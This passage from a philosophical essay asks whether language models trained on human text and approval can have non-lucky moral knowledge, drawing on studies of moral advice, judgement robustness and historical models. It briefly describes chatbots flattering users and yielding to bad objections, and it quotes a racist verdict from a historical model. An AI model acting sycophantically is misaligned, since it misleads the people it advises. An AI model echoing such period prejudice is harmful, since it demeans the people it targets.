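It can help another model use that information, though. Suppose the chatbot in our example gives the flattering answer 30% of the time when the man asks about the wedding. The same model might choose correctly 90% of the time when asked separately which of two replies is more honest about how he treated his sister. Training with that model as the judge and β at 0.5 would raise the probability of the true answer from 0.70 to over 0.99. The judge would have no information that the chatbot lacked, but its question would be clearer, and it wouldn't be replying to a man who hoped to hear that he was right.

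Written principles have some advantages over a crowd of judges. They are moral testimony, unlike much of a training corpus. If developers publish the principles, anyone can read and criticise them. A machine judge can also apply the same principle to both versions of a question, which would expose the habit of answering "no" to each.

But a short list of principles usually comes from a small group of people, and a mistake in it can affect every answer it applies to. If English gentlemen had written the list in 1780, it would probably have included respect for other people's property. A judge that applied this consistently would have approved of returning runaway slaves to their owners. Principles also leave many questions open. "Be honest and kind" doesn't settle how to answer the man who skipped the wedding, so a machine judge has to rely on what it learned from human text.

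A machine judge may also share the faults of the model it is judging, and it is least likely to detect errors that it would make itself. Kasat and colleagues used three different models to classify the answers, and these agreed closely, with average stages between 5.35 and 5.47. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, because all three models had been through approval training. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may respond to the same elevated language that the study was trying to see through.

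### When a computer can check the answer

When a computer checks a mathematical proof, the result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof looks. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, and correct proofs score 1 while everything else scores 0. With β at 0.1, training raises the proportion of correct proofs from 0.1% to about 96%. The model can learn to produce a proof nobody has written before, as long as it occasionally finds it by chance.

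Training for human approval does not protect a rare correct moral answer if the people judging it disagree. Suppose a model trained in Bentham's England argued, once in a thousand answers, that the law should not punish sex between men. Most people judging its answers would have rejected that one, and training on their approval would have made it rarer still. Approval training can take a model beyond what most people write, but only in a direction that the people judging its answers already favour.

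Shapira and colleagues contrast reward models with proof checkers. A proof checker that gives higher scores to bad proofs has a fault, which developers can fix. But a reward model is meant to record what people prefer, so it is working correctly when it gives higher scores to flattery because judges prefer it.

Developers can check some parts of a moral answer, and could reward a model for getting the facts right or for giving compatible advice when they reword a question. This would remove some errors that training for approval now misses. It wouldn't make up for judges who favour the wrong answer, because a complete egoist could pass every such test. He could get every fact right and still tell the man, however the question was worded, that he was right to watch the football.

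### People who take a model's advice

So far we have assumed that judges bring their own moral views to the answers they rate. But people increasingly get moral advice from the same kind of model they are judging. How much does that advice change their views?

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how advice changes people's judgements about everyday dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 for it online. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read advice favouring either the selfish or the altruistic choice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher. The advice shifted people's judgements by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the supposed author made no significant difference, even though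 people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people first tried a chatbot that gave either sensible or useless advice. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. Participants rated this version much less trustworthy, but when it later gave sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, they found it about as persuasive as the sensible version.

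The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the selfish choice. One group read good reasons, another read only a recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma, and a third read the absurd claim that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice, and good reasons were no more persuasive. The absurd claim moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model's moral advice as long as it seems good enough.

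People may have deferred a little less than this suggests. The restatement ended by mentioning the chance to sell the laptop for $300, which is the main reason to make the selfish choice, so participants who read it may have been weighing that reason again for themselves. The shifts were also modest, and nobody knows how long they last. But good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, when they ought to have persuaded them more.

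The people who take a model's advice also write the text that later models are trained on and judge their answers. Someone who sells the laptop online on a chatbot's advice may defend her decision on a forum, or give a high rating to the next model that recommends the same thing. The next model will benefit if the advice was good, but if it was bad, the mistake will look more and more like human opinion, much as the woman in Jones's example heard her own view about shellfish from somebody else.

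Tests of how often people and a model agree would make it hard to see whether people had adopted the model's moral mistakes. Suppose they disagree on 10 moral questions out of 100, and people come to accept the model's answer on three of them. Agreement then rises from 90% to 93%, whether or not the model was right about those three. Researchers could compare newer models with moral judgements that people recorded before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when few people had asked a chatbot for advice. But those judgements will be of little use for moral questions that have arisen since.

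## Whether a model with correct moral beliefs is right by luck

A model could finish this training with mostly correct moral beliefs and still be right by luck. It might have learned from the right people by chance, just as the traveller guessed the right time for her train. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling knowledge from beliefs that are correct by luck. To apply them to a model, we have to treat its settled answers as beliefs.

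### Sensitivity, safety and explanation

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief is knowledge only if it is sensitive, meaning that you would not hold it if it were false. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, someone who reads it on a 20-degree day forms a true belief about the temperature, but she would have believed the same thing on a 5-degree day.

Sensitivity is little help in judging whether a belief in a basic moral truth is correct by luck, because most realists think such truths are necessary. Philosophers usually count a conditional with an impossible "if" clause as true, whatever follows it, so any belief in a necessary truth counts as sensitive. The belief that torture is wrong would be sensitive even if someone held it only because they read it in a fortune cookie.

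The test is more useful for verdicts on particular cases, which depend on ordinary facts. The man who skipped his sister's wedding might have done nothing wrong if she had begged him to stay away. If a model would still have condemned him in that case, its actual verdict isn't sensitive, even if it is correct.

A belief is safe if you could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method. If the belief is a necessary truth, we have to consider what else the method might have led you to believe. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether slavery is wrong and gets the right answer. Her belief could not have been false, but it is unsafe because the coin could easily have landed the other way and given her a false one.

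Explanationists require an explanation connecting the belief with the fact. Often the fact helps to explain the belief, as iron's melting point helps to explain what we believe about it. If moral facts cause nothing, the explanation has to involve a third factor, like the publisher's arrangements in the newspaper example.

### Two copyists and two models

A copyist who has never left Paris carefully copies a good surveyor's map of Peru. She seems to know where the rivers run. If a river had run further east, the surveyor would have drawn it there, and so would she. She could not easily have gone wrong, and the river's course explains the line on her map.

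Another copyist opens a drawer of a hundred maps of Peru, 99 of them made up, and picks one at random that happens to be the surveyor's. Her copy is just as accurate. It is also sensitive, if we hold fixed which map she took, and the river still explains the line she drew. But her beliefs about Peru aren't safe, because she would almost certainly have copied a false map without noticing. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case of Alvin Goldman's, in which a driver looks at the only real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts.

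Suppose developers train two identical models, one on the writings of abolitionists and the other on the writings of a slaveholding society. The first model concludes that slavery is wrong, and the second concludes that it is permissible.

| Whose belief | Sensitive? | Safe? | Connected to the fact by an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyist with the surveyor's map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyist who picked it blindly | Yes, given that she picked it | No | Yes, though nothing explains her picking it |
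| Abolitionists' model | Yes, but trivially | Only if it could not easily have had the other corpus | Only if what makes slavery wrong helps to explain what the abolitionists wrote |

The objection is that the abolitionists' model, like the copyist with the drawer, is right only by luck. It learned in the same way as its twin, and its beliefs are correct only because somebody gave it the right texts.

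Whether this makes its belief unsafe depends on how we describe its method. Learning morality from whatever text it receives could easily have led the model to a false belief about slavery, but learning morality from abolitionists could not. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution. It may help to ask which other corpora a model could easily have had. A developer today would struggle to train a large commercial model entirely on a slaveholding society's writings, because most of the available text is far more recent.

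A modern model is still lucky to have been built so late, but it's possible to gain knowledge from a good source that one was lucky to have. In Nozick's example, a bystander sees Jesse James ride away from a robbery. James's mask slips, and the bystander recognises him from a wanted poster. The bystander was lucky to be looking at that moment, but he knows who the robber was.

So whether the model is right by luck depends on why the abolitionists opposed slavery. If the suffering of enslaved people moved them to write, and that suffering is part of what makes slavery wrong, they were like the bystander who saw the robber clearly. But suppose they opposed slavery only because their business rivals profited from it, and would have defended it if they had profited themselves. Then they were right by luck, and a model that learned from them would be too.

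### The parity reply

A child's morality depends on her upbringing in much the same way. A girl raised by abolitionists will probably oppose slavery, but she would probably have defended it if slaveholders had adopted her at birth.

Philosophers' beliefs can also depend on where they happened to study. G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while people who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. This troubled him, because he didn't think his reasons were better than theirs.

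If dependence on upbringing always ruled out knowledge, hardly anyone would know anything about morality. We have granted that people have some non-accidental grasp of it, so we can't call a model's correct moral beliefs lucky merely because a different corpus would have given it different ones. The objection succeeds only if there is some further relevant difference between a model and a child.

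One difference is that the child can later check what she learned. Suppose the copyist with the drawer travels to Peru with her map, and that each false map has a 50% chance of placing any given landmark correctly, independently of the other landmarks. When she set out, the chance that she had the surveyor's map was 1%. If the first five landmarks are where the map puts them, the chance rises to about 24%, and if the first ten are, it rises to about 91%.

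Under the realism we are assuming, nobody observes wrongness directly, as the copyist observes a river. But people do meet the victims of their moral mistakes. For example, a boy who has learned that servants don't mind being beaten may see a servant crying after a beating.

People also have feelings that can conflict with what they were taught. In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes it is a sin to help Jim escape from slavery, but he can't bring himself to turn Jim in and decides he would rather go to hell. His sympathy is a better guide than the morality he grew up with. A model trained on the writings of Huck's neighbours would learn their morality, and would learn about sympathy for people like Jim only if somebody had written about it.

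But contact with victims doesn't always correct a mistake. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s and saw the captives every day, but he didn't publicly condemn the trade until 1788. Thomas Clarkson turned against it largely through reading. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is right to enslave people against their will, and his reading for it disturbed him so much that he spent much of his life campaigning against the trade. A model can learn from the same kind of text if its corpus includes it. But Clarkson also went looking for more evidence, which a model can't do during imitation training.

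Other people may also argue with someone who states a bad moral view. A slaveholder's daughter who loses an argument about slavery may remember it for years. Users can argue with a chatbot too, but a model that tends to agree with its users will change its answer in response to bad objections as well as good ones. Even when the objection is good, the change usually lasts only until the conversation ends, unless developers use the exchange in later training.

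### How easily a verdict changes

A correct verdict may also be unsafe because the model would have given a different one if the question had been worded differently. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and somebody has to die. The options differed in features such as the number and ages of the victims. They presented each dilemma in 16 ways that should not have affected the verdict, such as swapping the order of the options or changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

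The largest of four models, with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer all 16 times in only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The other three did so in 1.3% or less. This is better than guessing, which would produce 16 matching answers about 0.003% of the time. The models are old now, and because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6, some answers would probably have changed even without rewording.

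Oh and Demberg also found a way for a model to look moral by accident. In dilemmas from an earlier study that varied the number of victims, choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group about three times in four. A model that merely liked the label "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to care about saving more lives. (It would also have seemed to prefer pets to people, because "Case 1" usually saved the pets.)

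Oh and Demberg report that the models did much better on easier questions, with high accuracy across different wordings when one option killed people and the other spared them. Even in the dilemmas, the largest model was most consistent in choosing to save more lives and to save humans over pets. Correct answers to such questions are less likely to depend on how the options are labelled.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, tested whether models repeat their own judgements. They asked six models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 90 short scenarios, and did this five times with the scenarios in different orders. On their stability scale, 1 means that the ratings kept the same pattern every time and 0 means that they had nothing in common. GPT-4 scored 0.77. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.51 overall, but only 0.05 on scenarios about loyalty.

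All five rounds took place within five hours, so they are poor evidence about stability over months. Companies also sometimes update their models without telling users, and GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem shifted noticeably within nine days.

A model's choices can also depend on irrelevant details of the case. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, told eight small models about something a person had done, then asked them to make an unrelated choice as that person. In one example, Alex has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The models were between 0.1 and 15.4 percentage points more likely to choose the best action when the person's past was good than when it was bad. In some models, somebody else's past also affected the choice.

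Having once helped a neighbour doesn't affect whether Alex should return the money. But the models had to answer as Alex, and people who have behaved well before may be more likely to do so again. The models could therefore have been predicting what he would do without changing their judgement of what he should do. La Cava and Tagarelli also point out that people's past conduct influences their later moral choices, so sensitivity to the past isn't unique to models.

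### Models trained on historical text

Researchers can now build something close to the twins in the thought experiment. Talkie's download page, *talkie 13b* (talkie-lm), offers a second model with the same design and amount of training computation, so that people can compare models trained on old and modern text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) points out that modern models all learned from the web, directly or through one another, and that other sources might produce very different models.

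Telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1930 isn't a good substitute, because the model has already learned what happened next. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* compares the model to a historian who studies the 1938 Munich Agreement but can't forget the Second World War.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of Talkie's moral judgements with its twin's, or a full moral evaluation of any other historical model, such as Ranke-4B. Luo and colleagues tested their 1913 model on language and on knowledge of 2,344 events, but report no moral test. The closest thing to a moral test is in a study by Yakura and colleagues, who collected moral verdicts from Talkie and GPT-5.5 for participants to guess. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of twelve questions. For example, Talkie called interracial marriage unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in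 marriage".

Ten out of twelve is probably far more disagreement than the models would show on moral questions in general. Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, some of them from surveys where public opinion had moved most. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose one. The two models also differ greatly in size and training, so the date of the text may not explain all of their disagreement.

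Comparing Talkie with its twin would remove most of these other differences. If both models condemned murder and cruelty to children, a model wouldn't need modern text to be right about them. If only the modern twin accepted interracial marriage, its correct view would depend on the text it was trained on. Researchers should probably compare the versions with only the first stage of training, because Talkie's developers trained its chat version with another language model as judge, and that judge could have passed on modern values.

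Yakura and colleagues also suggest building a series of models with cut-off dates from 1900 to 2000. This could show whether a verdict changes gradually as the text does or depends on a few decades of writing.

Such tests could show which model was right only to someone who already had a view on the question. They also might not separate moral mistakes from factual ones. Books from the 1920s contain a lot of false biology about race, so a model could oppose interracial marriage partly because it had learned from them to expect unhealthy children.

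Yakura and colleagues warn that the tests also would not show what people in 1930 believed. Talkie's answers matched the earliest available polls on only five of eight questions, and those polls dated from 1936 or later. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent the past, warns that a model of texts may not capture how their writers thought. People who build historical models mostly want them to reproduce their sources faithfully, so prejudiced output can be a sign of success. *Wieszcz-XIX* treats its models' antisemitic text as evidence that they had learned the period's writing, including its prejudices.

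### Whether reflection can repair a bad start

Some people who talked to Talkie pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted this in its judgements about particular groups. A more capable model might notice the contradiction itself and try to resolve it. People do something similar when they try to reach reflective equilibrium.

Noticing a contradiction doesn't show which belief to give up. Suppose 90% of the writers in a corpus support equality in the abstract, but 95% of them oppose interracial marriage. A model that kept whichever claim was more common would keep the prejudice and add an exception to the principle. It might reject the prejudice if it had learned to give general principles more weight than strong feelings about outsiders, but it would have learned that standard from the corpus too.

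A defender of the model can reply that people are in the same position. A woman who questions the morality her parents taught her relies on ideas about fairness and evidence that she also learned from somebody. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

Vavova's argument about evolution also applies to the twins. She thinks we can't get evidence that we are probably mistaken about a subject without assuming something about it. If we may assume that slavery is wrong, we can say that the slaveholders' model is mistaken, but then we have at least one moral belief with which to correct others. Without any moral assumptions, we can say only that the two models differ, and we have no evidence that the abolitionists' model is mistaken.

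This second half of the argument seems too quick when applied to the twins. If there is a right answer about slavery, one of the two models must be wrong, and we can know this without knowing which. Someone who chose between them by coin toss would have only an even chance of getting the right answer. Vavova also accepts that her argument gives us no positive reason to think our moral beliefs are correct.

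Researchers could test how much a model's starting point matters by letting both twins reflect for a long time and seeing whether they end up agreeing. The slaveholders' model might reason its way to abolition from its other beliefs, such as those about wages and children. If it did, a model's final view of slavery would depend less on which corpus it began with. The twins could still agree on a mistake, for example if both had learned from their corpora that fish feel nothing.

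If the twins each made their own views consistent and still disagreed, the abolitionists' model would be right, but reflection would not have made it any less lucky. This can happen to people too. Two thoughtful friends can argue about abortion for forty years and each become more consistent without coming closer to agreement.
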